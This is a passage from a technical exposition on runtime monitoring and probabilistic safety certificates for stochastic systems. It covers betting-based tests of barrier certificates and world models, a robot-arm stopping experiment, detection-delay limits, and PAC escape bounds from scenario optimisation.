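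For the walk, this explains where 0.6 comes from. Suppose the walk stands at x, below 10, and is going to escape. By the rule for conditional probabilities, the chance that its next step is a rise is

0.4 × h(x + 1)/h(x) = 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

A walk that escapes despite a 0.4 probability of rising at each step therefore has the same distribution, up to the moment of escape, as a walk with a 0.6 probability. Both take 50 steps to escape on average. An engineer can't use the path of an escaped walk to tell a bad model from bad luck. The only evidence is the escape itself, which has probability 1 under the 0.6 model and 1 in 57.7 under the 0.4 model.

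### When the model allows several laws

By Ville's theorem, an event has probability at most a under a single probability law exactly when some martingale that starts at 1 exceeds every level below 1/a whenever the event occurs. This holds for every event, including those that no observer could confirm in finite time. A world model often specifies a family of laws instead of one, and Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2023) extend the theorem to such families in *A composite generalization of Ville’s martingale theorem using e-processes*.

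Their version replaces martingales with e-processes and the event's probability with a quantity they call its inverse capital measure. To calculate it, consider all the stopping rules that are sure to stop if the event occurs. For each rule, find the highest probability of stopping under any law in the family. The inverse capital measure is the infimum of these probabilities over all such rules. If it is ν, then for every level below 1/ν some e-process reaches that level whenever the event occurs, and no e-process is sure to exceed 1/ν.

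An example from Ruf and colleagues shows that the worst-case probability of the event can't replace ν. Suppose a machine prints zeros forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise prints n zeros, then a single 1, then only zeros, where n is fixed but unknown. The event "only zeros" has probability 1/2 for every n. But an observer who is sure to stop on an endless run of zeros must stop after some finite number m of zeros. If n is at least m, the machine always prints m zeros first, so the observer is certain to stop. The inverse capital measure is therefore 1, and no e-process is sure to grow when the machine prints only zeros.

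Escape avoids this difficulty because an observer can stop exactly when it occurs. The inverse capital measure of escape is the worst-case escape probability. If this probability is at most ε, we get an e-process by starting at zero and jumping to 1/ε when the system escapes. Its expected value at any stopping time is at most the escape probability divided by ε, which is at most 1 under every law in the family. This e-process gives no warning before the escape, and it is not a supermartingale, since a nonnegative supermartingale that reaches zero has to stay there.

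A family of laws can have a small worst-case escape probability but no useful certificate. Imagine a system whose first step takes it either left or right. Under law 1, it goes left with probability 0.99 and stays safe there, but if it goes right, it always escapes. Under law 2, it goes right with probability 0.99 and stays safe there, but if it goes left, it always escapes. The escape probability is 1 percent under both laws. But a certificate valid for both must be at least 1 on the left because of law 2 and at least 1 on the right because of law 1. Its starting value must therefore also be at least 1, so it cannot give a bound below 100 percent.

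If the environment may instead switch laws at every step, it can send the system left with law 1 and make it escape from there with law 2. The worst-case escape probability is then 100 percent, and the certificate's bound is correct. The same distinction explains why no single bet worked against a walk with a constant but unknown probability of a rise. If that probability could change freely at every step, even a perfectly alternating walk would be consistent with the null, so there would be no violation to detect.

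Kurečka and colleagues study robust models that allow this switching. The models have finitely many states and assign to each history a set of possible probability distributions for the next state. The environment may choose a different distribution from the set after every history. Each set is a polytope, meaning it consists of all weighted averages of finitely many distributions. For example, an interval model might allow a move to succeed with any probability between 0.65 and 0.85.

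For these models they prove that, given any monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later on every history the model allows. The proof starts from a process that is zero until the original monitor's alarm and 1/α afterwards, which is an e-process for the reason given above. Because the environment can switch freely between distributions, an earlier theorem gives a single process that is a supermartingale under all the laws and is never smaller than this e-process. Every test supermartingale is a product of fair bets, since the ratio of each value to the previous one is the payoff of such a bet.

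Kurečka and colleagues state the theorem for monitors, but it also gives a converse for certificates. A monitor that raises its alarm when the system escapes is valid at level ε exactly when the worst-case escape probability is at most ε. In that case, the theorem gives a test supermartingale W_t that is at least 1/ε on escape. The process ε × W_t then starts at ε, does not rise on average under any law in the model, and is at least 1 on escape, so it is a barrier certificate, although it may depend on the whole history instead of only the present state.

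The theorem guarantees that a good betting monitor exists but gives no practical rule for choosing its bets. The barrier's own test stakes everything on B. This is always valid, but the wealth grows slowly or even shrinks if the real system departs from the model in a way that B does not bet on.

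## Testing a certificate while the system runs

The barrier's own test fixes every bet in advance. Three papers from October 2026 instead describe monitors that choose their bets from what the system has done so far. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* and Giacobbe and colleagues test the drift condition, while Kurečka and colleagues test the world model behind it. With a constant alarm threshold of 1/α, Ville's inequality keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α for all of these monitors. How soon they detect a real fault depends on the bets, and the alarm must come early enough for an engineer to stop the system before it escapes.

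### Bets that follow the barrier

Let d_t = B(x_t) − B(x_{t−1}) be the barrier's increment at step t. As before, a bet of size λ_t multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ_t d_{t+1}. Because the barrier is nonnegative, it can fall by at most B(x_t) in one step, so a bet of at most 1/B(x_t) keeps the wealth nonnegative. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* also caps the bet at a fixed value (100 in the experiments), because 1/B(x_t) becomes very large where the barrier is close to zero.

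Within these limits, the bet depends on two running sums:

S_t = γS_{t−1} + d_t and Q_t = γQ_{t−1} + d_t².

The bet is S_t/Q_t if S_t is positive, and zero otherwise. This ratio comes from approximating log(1 + λd) as λd − λ²d²/2 when the bet λ is small. Summing over past increments d gives λS − λ²Q/2, which is largest at λ = S/Q. The bet is therefore roughly the one that would have earned the most in the recent past.

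The factor γ gives older increments less weight. In the experiments it is 0.92, so an increment loses half its weight in about eight steps. If γ were 1, S_t would be B(x_t) − B(x_0), and after a long initial fall the barrier would have to climb back above its starting value before the rule placed another bet.

On the example walk, the rule places no bet on the first step. If the walk rises to 1, S/Q is about 115, but 1/B(1) is 38, so the rule places the barrier's own bet of 38. If the walk then falls back to 0, S becomes slightly negative and the rule stops betting. The barrier's own test would keep betting and lose a third of its wealth each time the walk fell again.

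The false-alarm guarantee holds for any γ and any cap, since each bet depends only on earlier increments. A poor choice only delays detection.

### A threshold that moves

Many systems run in episodes with a known maximum length K, such as one attempt at a task. The monitor can then use a threshold that changes during the episode and raise an alarm at step t if

M_t ≥ a^(K−t)/α.

With a = 1, this is the usual constant threshold. If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α, so an early alarm needs stronger evidence. If a is below 1, it starts low and rises to 1/α, so an early alarm needs less evidence.

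To bound the false alarms, stop the wealth at the first alarm or at step K, whichever comes first. If the certificate is valid, the average stopped wealth is at most 1. An episode whose first alarm comes at step s contributes at least a^(K−s)/α, so

sum over s = 1, ..., K of a^(K−s) × P(first alarm at step s) ≤ α.

When a is 1 or more, every weight in this sum is at least 1, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most α, and the chance of one by step t is at most α/a^(K−t). When a is below 1, the weights can be as small as a^(K−1), and the bound on the total chance rises to α/a^(K−1). With K = 400 and α = 5 percent, one early-alarm setting in the experiments starts the threshold at 7.4 instead of 20 and raises the bound to 13.6 percent. The late-alarm setting starts the threshold at about 1,090.

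The threshold must be at least 1/α at every step to keep the probability of crossing it at or below α for every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. If the threshold is lower at some step, a martingale that stays at 1 until that step, then jumps either to the threshold or to zero, reaches the threshold with probability above α.

The guarantee also covers only one episode, so the chance of a false alarm builds up over repeated episodes. An engineer could limit the total chance by halving α for each new episode, but if α starts at 2.5 percent, the tenth episode needs a wealth of 20,480 to raise an alarm.

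### Valid and invalid certificates

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* simulates two systems with valid certificates and two with invalid ones. It runs each system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, for up to 400 steps per run, with α = 5 percent.

The simplest system's state is a single number x, and the system is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. Its next state is (0.5 + 1.5u)x(1 − x²), where u is uniformly random between −1 and 1, and its certificate is B(x) = x². The average of (0.5 + 1.5u)² is 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which never exceeds x² while the system is safe. The other valid certificate is a polynomial of degree 10 for a two-dimensional oscillator.

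In one of the invalid cases, a random push acts on this oscillator from step 100 while the certificate stays the same. In the other, both the controller and the barrier are neural networks trained on samples. For each case the paper gives a state at which the barrier rises on average. The table shows the results with the constant threshold. "Worst start" is the highest alarm rate from any starting state, and "starts above 5%" is the share of starting states with an alarm rate above α.

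| System | Certificate | Barrier's own bet: worst start | Starts above 5% | Adaptive bet: worst start | Starts above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | Valid | 4.8% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with push | Invalid | 100% | 18.1% | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| Neural networks | Invalid | 69.4% | 24.0% | 96.3% | 79.0% |

The adaptive bet detects the faults from far more starting states than the barrier's own bet, which does well only where B(x_0) is small, because an alarm requires the barrier to grow twentyfold. On the pushed oscillator, the barrier's own bet also loses wealth during the first 100 steps, when the barrier is falling.

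An alarm is evidence that the drift condition fails, but a system can violate that condition and still stay safe. The push broke the oscillator's drift condition and led to an alarm in 47 percent of a million runs (with the late-alarm threshold), but the oscillator never left its safe set. The system with neural networks left its safe set in 42.9 percent of runs. Stopping each run at the alarm lowered this to 22.7 percent, so more than half of the escapes still happened. The evidence in that system took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and no run raised an alarm in a test with 100-step episodes.

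### Stopping a robot arm

The paper's robot experiment uses π0.5, a pre-trained neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. The three tasks are opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. A run is unsafe if the arm leaves a box-shaped workspace. Each task has its own barrier, a neural network trained on 20 fault-free runs, and no verifier has checked these barriers.

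The experimenters injected six faults. Three rotate the arm's horizontal movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combines the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignores small commands, and two push the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Running each fault from ten starting positions per task gives 180 faulty runs. When the monitor raises an alarm, the brakes lock the arm.

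The stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180. Few of the faulty runs completed their task, 12 without the stop and 10 with it. This is mostly due to the faults themselves, but an arm locked by the stop also cannot finish its task. These results use the early-alarm threshold with α = 10 percent and K = 300, so the wealth needed for an alarm starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10. The guaranteed false-alarm level is therefore about 27 percent, not 10.

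| | No stop | Early-alarm threshold | Constant threshold | Late-alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 46.11% | 10.56% | 22.22% | 36.11% |
| Tasks completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 5.56% | 6.67% |
| Guaranteed false-alarm level | none needed | 27% | 10% | 10% |

None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of 9 percent would still produce no alarms in 30 runs about 6 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the learned barrier meets the drift condition when the system has no fault, and nobody has proved that it does.

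Some exits came before any alarm, most often in the drawer task under the 25-newton push and in the bowl task under the two larger rotations, where the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. When an alarm came first, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

The experimenters had to repair the policy to get the tasks done. They used three extra runs per task and fault to estimate how the fault changed the arm's response to commands, then corrected the commands accordingly. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once.

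Whether a robot should stop at an alarm depends on how much an unnecessary stop sets it back. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this for π0.5 and another robot policy by restoring saved moments of simulated runs and trying different responses from each. They assumed that a stopped robot resets and starts the task again. Under that assumption, even an ideal detector that spots every failure immediately would save time only if it interrupted at most 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. But all the failures in their data were timeouts. An engineer can accept many more false alarms if a failure means a collision, although a guaranteed false-alarm level of 27 percent is still far above 3 percent.

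### Betting against a world model

Kurečka and colleagues test whether the world model's probabilities are right, so their monitor needs no barrier. Each bet must be fair, meaning its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows.

Besides the scaling method explained earlier, Kurečka and colleagues use one that starts from q, the distribution the bettor believes in. It finds the permitted distribution p* closest to q, measured by the relative entropy of q with respect to p*, and pays q(x)/p*(x) if the next state is x. If the model permits q, then p* is q and every payoff is 1, so the bettor risks nothing.

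In the running example of Kurečka and colleagues, an agent on a line of 13 cells tries to move left or right at each step. According to the model, the intended move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent moves the opposite way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves left with probability 0.55. A bettor who knew this would multiply her wealth by 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, after a successful move right and by 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, after a failed one. Her log wealth would grow on average by 0.051 per attempted move right and 0.021 per attempted move left. If the agent tries to go left 90 percent of the time, she needs about 124 steps to multiply her initial wealth by 20, close to the 130 that Kurečka and colleagues report.

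A real monitor has to learn the wind from the data, and how long this takes depends on what it can use:

| Information behind the bets | Steps to alarm, best fixed bet | Steps to alarm, while learning |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 130 | no learning needed |
| Position on the line | 175 | 350 |
| Score for the model's predictions | 650 | 1,200 |
| Separate estimate for every cell and move | not reported | 2,100 |

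Separate estimates are slow because they ignore that the wind is the same in every cell. The score-based bets adapt a method from *Alignment Monitoring* (2025), which scores how well each outcome agrees with the model's prediction and tracks the average score with a confidence sequence. A score has few parameters to learn, but it can miss a fault entirely. If the agent goes left and right equally often, its intended moves succeed 75 percent of the time overall, which is what the middle of the model's range predicts. The scores then cannot reveal the wind, however long the agent runs.

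Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that divides its initial wealth equally among 300 randomly chosen betting rules. Each rule multiplies features of a move, such as the new position, by fixed coefficients and weights each possible next state by the exponential of the sum of these products. The monitor's total wealth is always at least 1/300 of what the best of these rules would have earned with all the money, so its log wealth is at most 5.7 lower. The researchers prove that for a mixture over all possible coefficients, this gap grows only with the logarithm of time, while the log wealth of a good rule grows in proportion to time.

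The monitors were tested on 925 cases from 23 simulated environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps in each case. In the 148 cases where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. A bettor with the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The mixture missed the fault in 5.0 percent of these runs, the score-based monitor in 15.8 percent and the monitor with separate estimates in 21.5 percent. In the environments with wind, a mixture that used the agent's position caught nearly twice as many faults as one that didn't.

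These shares leave out the faults that even the bettor who knew the true probabilities missed. She had too little evidence after 10,000 steps in nearly 10 percent of the roughly 233,000 runs with a wrong model.

A certificate can be valid even when the model is wrong. If the model gives the example walk a probability of exactly 0.4 of rising and the true value is 0.3, a monitor that tests the model will eventually raise an alarm, even though the walk is safer than the certificate guarantees. Testing the drift condition instead avoids such alarms. A test of the model, however, can use every feature of the system's behaviour, including those that hardly change the barrier.

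### When escape comes before the evidence

Suppose the example walk's probability of a rise has drifted from 0.4 to 0.45 before the run starts. Its escape probability from 0 is then 13.4 percent instead of the certified 1.7 percent. Even with the best bet, an observer who keeps counting rises and falls after any escape needs about 580 steps to reach a wealth of 20.

No test that is certain to reject eventually can go below the lower limit of log(1/α) divided by the relative entropy. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves this for every α, not only small ones, when the observations are independent and identically distributed.

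The walks that escape do so much sooner. A 0.45 walk that escapes behaves like a 0.55 walk, by the same argument that turned 0.4 into 0.6 earlier. It climbs 0.1 per step on average and takes an average of 100 steps to reach 10, though half of the escapes happen within 70 steps. The best bet against 0.4 multiplies wealth by 1.125 after a rise and by 0.917 after a fall. It cannot reach a wealth of 20 in the first 128 steps while the walk is at 10 or below, and about three quarters of the escapes happen within those steps.

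| True probability of a rise | Escape probability | Average steps to escape, if it happens | Least average steps to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.0% | 63 | 3,600 |
| 0.45 | 13.4% | 100 | 580 |
| 0.55 | 100% | 100 | 66 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 50 | 37 |

The monitor is fast enough to catch faults that make escape certain. It is too slow for a moderate fault that multiplies the risk of escape by eight, because a walk can escape after a short run of unlucky steps, while evidence of a slightly higher probability takes hundreds of steps to accumulate.

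The barrier's own bet raises its alarm at height 8, so a walk that starts at 0 always triggers the alarm before it reaches 10. Under the 0.45 model, two thirds of the walks that reach 8 would go on to escape if nobody stopped them. In 30 percent of these escapes, the walk reaches 10 just two steps after the alarm.

This works because the bet in effect sets a threshold at 8. It is still a poor test of the model, since most 0.45 walks never trigger it, and it gives no warning if the walk starts at 5.

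An observer can again split her money equally between the two bets. If the walk reaches 9, the barrier's bet is worth 19.2 and the other at least 1.4, so the total exceeds 20. She therefore gets an alarm before every escape from 0, and if the walk continues with a probability of 0.45, she is also certain to detect the change eventually.

### Faults that begin late

So far the fault has been present from the start. If it begins later, a plain test also has to recover the wealth it lost before the change. While the walk's probability is still 0.4, the bet aimed at 0.45 loses about 0.0051 in log wealth per step. After 1,000 such steps the wealth is down to 0.006, and detection takes about 1,570 steps from the change instead of 580. After a million such steps, detection would take almost another million. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026)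 finds the same problem in test martingales that compare each new observation with earlier ones, where the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

Giacobbe and colleagues address this by keeping some of the money in reserve and using it to start new bets at regular intervals. The jth new bet receives a share proportional to 1/(j + 1)², so the reserve never runs out. If a new bet on 0.45 starts every 100 steps, the one starting at step one million has about 6 billionths of the original money. But its wealth grows exponentially, so the bet still raises an alarm after about 4,300 steps.

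The detection delay unavoidably depends on when the change occurs. According to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), if a detector's chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most α, then for some change between times t and 2t its expected delay is at least of order log(t/α) divided by the relative entropy, even if the probabilities before and after the change are known.

An engineer can remove this dependence by accepting false alarms at a limited rate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, require only that the average time to a false alarm be at least 1/α. One of their methods resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so earlier losses never accumulate. If false alarms are limited to at most one per million steps on average, this method would detect the change to 0.45 within about 2,700 steps on average, whenever the change came. However, the monitor no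 longer has a fixed bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and if it runs indefinitely, it is practically certain to raise one.

### What silence shows

Ville's inequality limits how often the monitor raises an alarm when the certificate is valid, but not how often it misses an invalid certificate. An engineer therefore can't learn anything from the absence of an alarm without knowing how likely an alarm would have been if the certificate were wrong. That likelihood depends on how large the fault is, how long it lasts and which bets the monitor uses.

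Giacobbe and colleagues give a bound of this kind. They divide each increment of the barrier, less any change that the certificate allows, by a limit on how far it can fall, which gives a score of at least −1. Suppose that the expected score is at least ε on each of N steps and that no score exceeds 1. A bettor who has wealth ρ at the start and stakes ε/2 each time then raises an alarm within these steps with probability at least 1 − β if

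N ≥ (8/ε²) × log(1/(αρβ)).

For the example walk, one can choose the scale so that a rise scores 1 and a fall scores −2/3. If the probability of a rise is 0.45, the expected score is 1/12. With α and β both at 5 percent and a starting wealth of 1, the formula gives an N of about 6,900 steps. This overestimates the time needed, since the best bet would reach the same 95 percent chance of an alarm after about 1,500 steps. With that bet, 1,500 steps without an alarm are good evidence that the probability of a rise was not steadily at 0.45 or above. The absence of an alarm in the first 100 steps is no evidence, because the best bet could not have raised one by then.

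In their experiments, weakening a standard feedback controller by 5 percent broke the drift condition at every step, yet each of the three betting rules raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20 percent, every rule raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations depending on the rule.

Faults confined to part of the state space are even harder to detect. In a model of a heated building with an 8 percent loss of heating, the condition failed at about a quarter of the observations. Two of the three rules never raised an alarm, because the barrier still fell on average over the whole run. The third rule, which gives more weight to past observations from states near the current one, detected the fault in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. In a model of water tanks where the condition failed at 5.5 percent of the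 observations, none of the three rules raised an alarm in any run.

The absence of an alarm is also no evidence about states that the system has not visited, such as icy roads for a delivery robot that has only driven on dry ones, and it does not rule out a future change. To show that the risk is low, and not merely that no fault has been found, an engineer has to make "the risk is too high" the null hypothesis and collect enough data to reject it.

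## Infinite-time escape bounds from finitely many samples

For the example walk, "the risk is too high" could mean that the probability of a rise is above 0.42. Suppose an engineer does not know this probability but has a record of about 3,300 past steps, 40 percent of them rises. An exact binomial test at level δ = 1 percent then rejects every probability above 0.42, so 0.42 is an upper confidence limit.

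As with the limit of 0.45 earlier, the engineer can then build a barrier that is valid for every probability up to 0.42, namely B(x) = (0.58/0.42)^(x − 10). If the limit is correct, a walk that starts at 0 therefore escapes with probability at most

(0.42/0.58)^10 = 4.0 percent,

however long it runs. A finite record has given a bound for an unlimited future.

### Adding the two risks

If the walk escapes, either the limit was wrong, which has probability at most δ, or the limit was right and the walk escaped anyway, which has probability at most ε = 4.0 percent. The probability of escape is therefore at most δ + ε, or 5 percent, and neither term grows with time. Computer scientists call such two-part statements "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where δ bounds the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

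More data reduce both δ and ε, but ε can't fall below the walk's true escape probability of 1.7 percent. With about 13,800 steps instead of 3,300, δ falls from 1 percent to one in a million. A longer record can also bring the limit closer to 0.4, which lowers ε towards 1.7 percent.

The engineer has to fix the number of steps in advance to use the binomial limit. To check the limit after every step and stop once it reaches 0.42, the engineer needs a confidence sequence. With bets aimed at 0.4, the limit takes about 5,600 steps to reach 0.42.

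The parameter δ is the chance, before the engineer collects the data, that the limit will turn out wrong. The share of issued certificates that are wrong also depends on how many of the systems engineers test are unsafe. If nearly all of the tested systems are unsafe, most certificates may be wrong.

The calculation assumes the engineer knows that every step is up or down by 1 and that the probability of a rise is the same at every position and after every history. A step taken at −50 is then as informative as one taken at 9, so the engineer never has to watch the walk near the edge. The calculation also assumes that this probability never changes and that the data are independent of the run the bound covers. If the data were the first steps of that run, the walk would have moved, and the engineer would have to apply the barrier at its present position. At 5, for example, the bound is 20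 percent. Selecting the data can also bias the estimate. Records of only the walks that are still safe would understate the probability of a rise, because walks with many rises have dropped out.

### Two worlds that look the same

Even a cleverer method would need these assumptions, because no method can use the recorded steps to distinguish between the following two worlds. In world 1, the probability of a rise is always 0.4. In world 2, it is 0.4 for the n steps that the engineer records and 0.6 from then on, so the walk is certain to escape.

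Any record of n steps is equally likely in both worlds, so a method that turns the record into a certificate of, say, at most 5 percent escape risk issues that certificate equally often in both. The certificate is always wrong in world 2, so a method with an error probability of at most δ can issue it there with probability at most δ. The same limit applies in world 1, where the certificate would be true, so the method is almost useless there. A larger n doesn't help, because for every n there is a world that changes just after step n.

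Assuming that the probabilities never change is not enough either. Suppose that in world 2 every step also has a one-in-a-million chance of jumping straight to 10. Escape is again certain, but there is a 99.7 percent chance that 3,300 recorded steps contain no such jump. A method that certifies the ordinary walk in 99 percent of cases would therefore also certify this one in more than 98 percent.

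In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a coin. The probability of ever getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and no finite series of tails can settle which. An engineer can get around this by knowing either which transitions are possible or a lower limit on their probabilities. If that limit is 1 percent, 459 steps without a given transition are enough to rule it out with 99 percent confidence.

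Every method for learning certificates from data has to supply something of this kind. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles and sorts the guarantees into three groups. Statistical guarantees rely on random samples from the distribution the system will later face. The second group relies on a known limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can vary between neighbouring states. The third relies on structure, such as a larger state always leading to a larger next state.

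### When staying safe forever is possible

Wu and colleagues establish what must be true of a system for any useful infinite-time bound to exist. The next state is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, d_t), where f is a continuous function that the engineer knows and d_t is a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The engineer knows the set D of possible disturbances but not their distribution. Both D and the safe set are compact (closed and bounded). The distribution has full support, so disturbances close to any given point of D have positive probability.

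A robust invariant set is one that no disturbance in D can make the system leave. By their theorem, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a nonempty, compact robust invariant set.

One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in such a set never leaves it. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability that a system starting at x stays safe forever, and suppose V is positive somewhere. Wu and colleagues first show that V has a maximum m on the safe set, which requires the safe set to be compact and f to be continuous. Let S be the set of states where V equals m.

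At a state in S, the average of V over the next state is also m. No next state can have a higher value, so the next state must also be in S with probability 1. The system therefore stays in S forever with probability 1, and m must be 1. Suppose some disturbance in D could push the system out of S. Because S is closed and f is continuous, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same, and together they have positive probability. This contradicts the system staying in S with probability 1, so no disturbance in D can push it out.

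Under these conditions, the best possible chance of staying safe forever is therefore 1 if the safe set contains a robust invariant set and 0 otherwise. The argument resembles the earlier one about the minimum of a barrier, with the safety probability in place of the barrier.

The theorem explains why the example walk with a floor at −5 is certain to escape. Its safe set is the fifteen integers from −5 to 9. Fifteen rises in a row take the walk out of this set from any starting point in it, so no nonempty subset is robust invariant. The theorem does not apply to the original walk, whose safe set has no lower limit.

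Now suppose that the walk stops permanently when it reaches −5. The state −5 is then a robust invariant set, and the escape probability from 0 is 1.5 percent. But if a disturbance can move the stopped walk off −5 with a probability of one in a million per step, escape is certain again, and a few thousand recorded steps would probably not include that disturbance. The theorem is therefore most sensitive to its assumption about which disturbances are possible. One overlooked disturbance can raise the walk's escape probability from 1.5 percent to 100 percent, while a small error in the probability of a rise changes it only slightly.

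### The two-stage method

Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-stage method. The first stage finds a robust invariant set S inside the safe set using only f and D, so it needs no samples. The second stage uses recorded disturbances to bound the chance that the system leaves the safe set before it reaches S, since the risk is zero once the system is in S.

For the second stage, a computer searches for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and grows by a fixed factor γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches S. Let H be the largest value of h on the part of the safe set outside S. If h starts at β and keeps growing, it would exceed H after at most

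K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down, so the system must have arrived in S by then. With γ = 1.1, for example, a starting value of a quarter of H gives K = 15.

The computer can only require growth under the M disturbances in the record. A new disturbance may break the condition, with some probability r per step. The chance of arriving safely is then at least (1 − r)^K, which makes the escape probability for all time at most

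ε = 1 − (1 − r)^K.

As discussed at the start, a constant risk at every step rules out any infinite-time bound, but here the system faces that risk for at most K steps.

To bound r, Wu and colleagues use scenario optimisation, a method that solves an optimisation problem under randomly sampled constraints. If the problem is convex and has m unknown coefficients, at most m of the samples determine the solution, and the computer could discard the rest without changing it. Now draw one more disturbance. By symmetry, it is no more likely than any other to be among the few that matter, so it breaks the condition with an average probability of at most m/(M + 1). To keep the probability below r with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

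M ≥ (2/r) × (ln(1/δ) + m).

Each sampled disturbance must satisfy the growth condition at every state outside S, so the guarantee covers all the states the system may visit.

A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, and the computer implementation adds one more unknown. With δ = 0.1 percent, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Risk per step r | Samples M | ε if K = 1 | ε if K = 5 | ε if K = 15 |
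|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 306 | 15% | 56% | 91% |
| 5% | 917 | 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 3% | 1,528 | 3% | 14% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 45,816 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra samples. At r = 3 percent, lowering δ to one in a million adds only 460. The implementation also draws a second, independent batch of disturbances to fix some auxiliary polynomials, which doubles the total in the experiments. Each additional sample adds a constraint on h, so lowering r, which requires more samples, tends to shrink the region the method can certify.

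### How the method performs

In the first example of Wu and colleagues, the state is a point in the plane and the safe set is the disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies the point's distance ρ from the centre by |0.5 + (0.4 + ρ²)d|, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, d = 1, this factor is 0.9 + ρ², which is at most 1 only if ρ² is at most 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore the disc where ρ² ≤ 0.1, which covers 10 percent of the safe set. Worst-case analysis cannot certify any state outside this disc, because it does not depend on how likely each value of d is. In fact d is nearly always close to zero, so a typical step roughly halves the distance. The samples reflect this, so the two-stage method can certify most of the safe set.

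The table gives the share of the safe set that the method certified in four of the nine test systems, with r = 3 percent and δ = 0.1 percent.

| System | Robust invariant set | Safe forever with probability at least 80% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the disc | 10.0% | 42.8% | 74.2% |
| Predators and prey | 66.9% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Jet engine | 65.0% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
| Six-dimensional system | 6.5% | 19.1% | 72.5% |

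In all nine systems, the region certified at 80 percent was larger than the region worst-case methods could certify. Still, an escape probability of up to 20 percent would be unacceptable for most real machines.

The bounds can also be far above the true risk. For the point that starts at distance 0.45, K is 2 and the certified bound on the escape probability is 5.9 percent. The point can move outward from there only if a disturbance exceeds 0.83, which has a probability below 10^−50 under the experiment's distribution. The engineer isn't supposed to know that distribution, and couldn't establish from 1,528 samples that a disturbance is nearly that rare.

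For the predator-prey model, Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps from each of 100,000 starting states. The observed rates of staying safe were all above the certified bounds. With a much smaller invariant set, which covered 11.6 percent of the safe set, they could still certify 89.1 percent of the safe set. An engineer therefore doesn't need to find the largest invariant set, though a smaller one can take longer to reach, which can weaken the bounds.

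### What other methods know and sample

Methods that learn certificates differ in what the engineer must know beforehand, and not all give an infinite-time bound. All the methods below assume that the process generating the data does not change.

| Method | Known in advance | Sampled | Escape bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier that holds for the sampled disturbances | Equations, set of possible disturbances | Disturbances | Grows with time |
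| Invariant set and growth function | Equations, set of possible disturbances | Disturbances | Horizon-free |
| Barrier tested on plausible models | Form of the equations, prior probabilities for their constants | Noisy measurements of one run | Horizon-free, without random disturbances |
| Confidence sequences for a decision process | States, actions and possible transitions | Transitions in repeated runs | Horizon-free |

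The first method comes from *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It also uses scenario optimisation, but its function h may shrink by a fixed factor at each step, and the system has no invariant set to reach. At each step, the system stays in the region where h is positive with probability at least 1 − r, so it stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − r)^k. In the disc example with r = 3 percent, this method certifies almost the whole safe set, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe is below 5 percent after 100 steps.

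The paper also describes a problem with certificates that a computer chooses from data. A guarantee may hold with 99.9 percent confidence for any one state fixed in advance, yet for almost every data set the chosen function may fail at some other state. A running system visits many states that were not fixed in advance, so the guarantee must hold for all states at once. Scenario optimisation provides such a guarantee. In the paper's analysis, an alternative based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is, covers only one state at a time. It also needs more samples than scenario optimisation, about 19,400 compared with 1,461 for 15 coefficients, r = 3 percent and δ = 0.1 percent.

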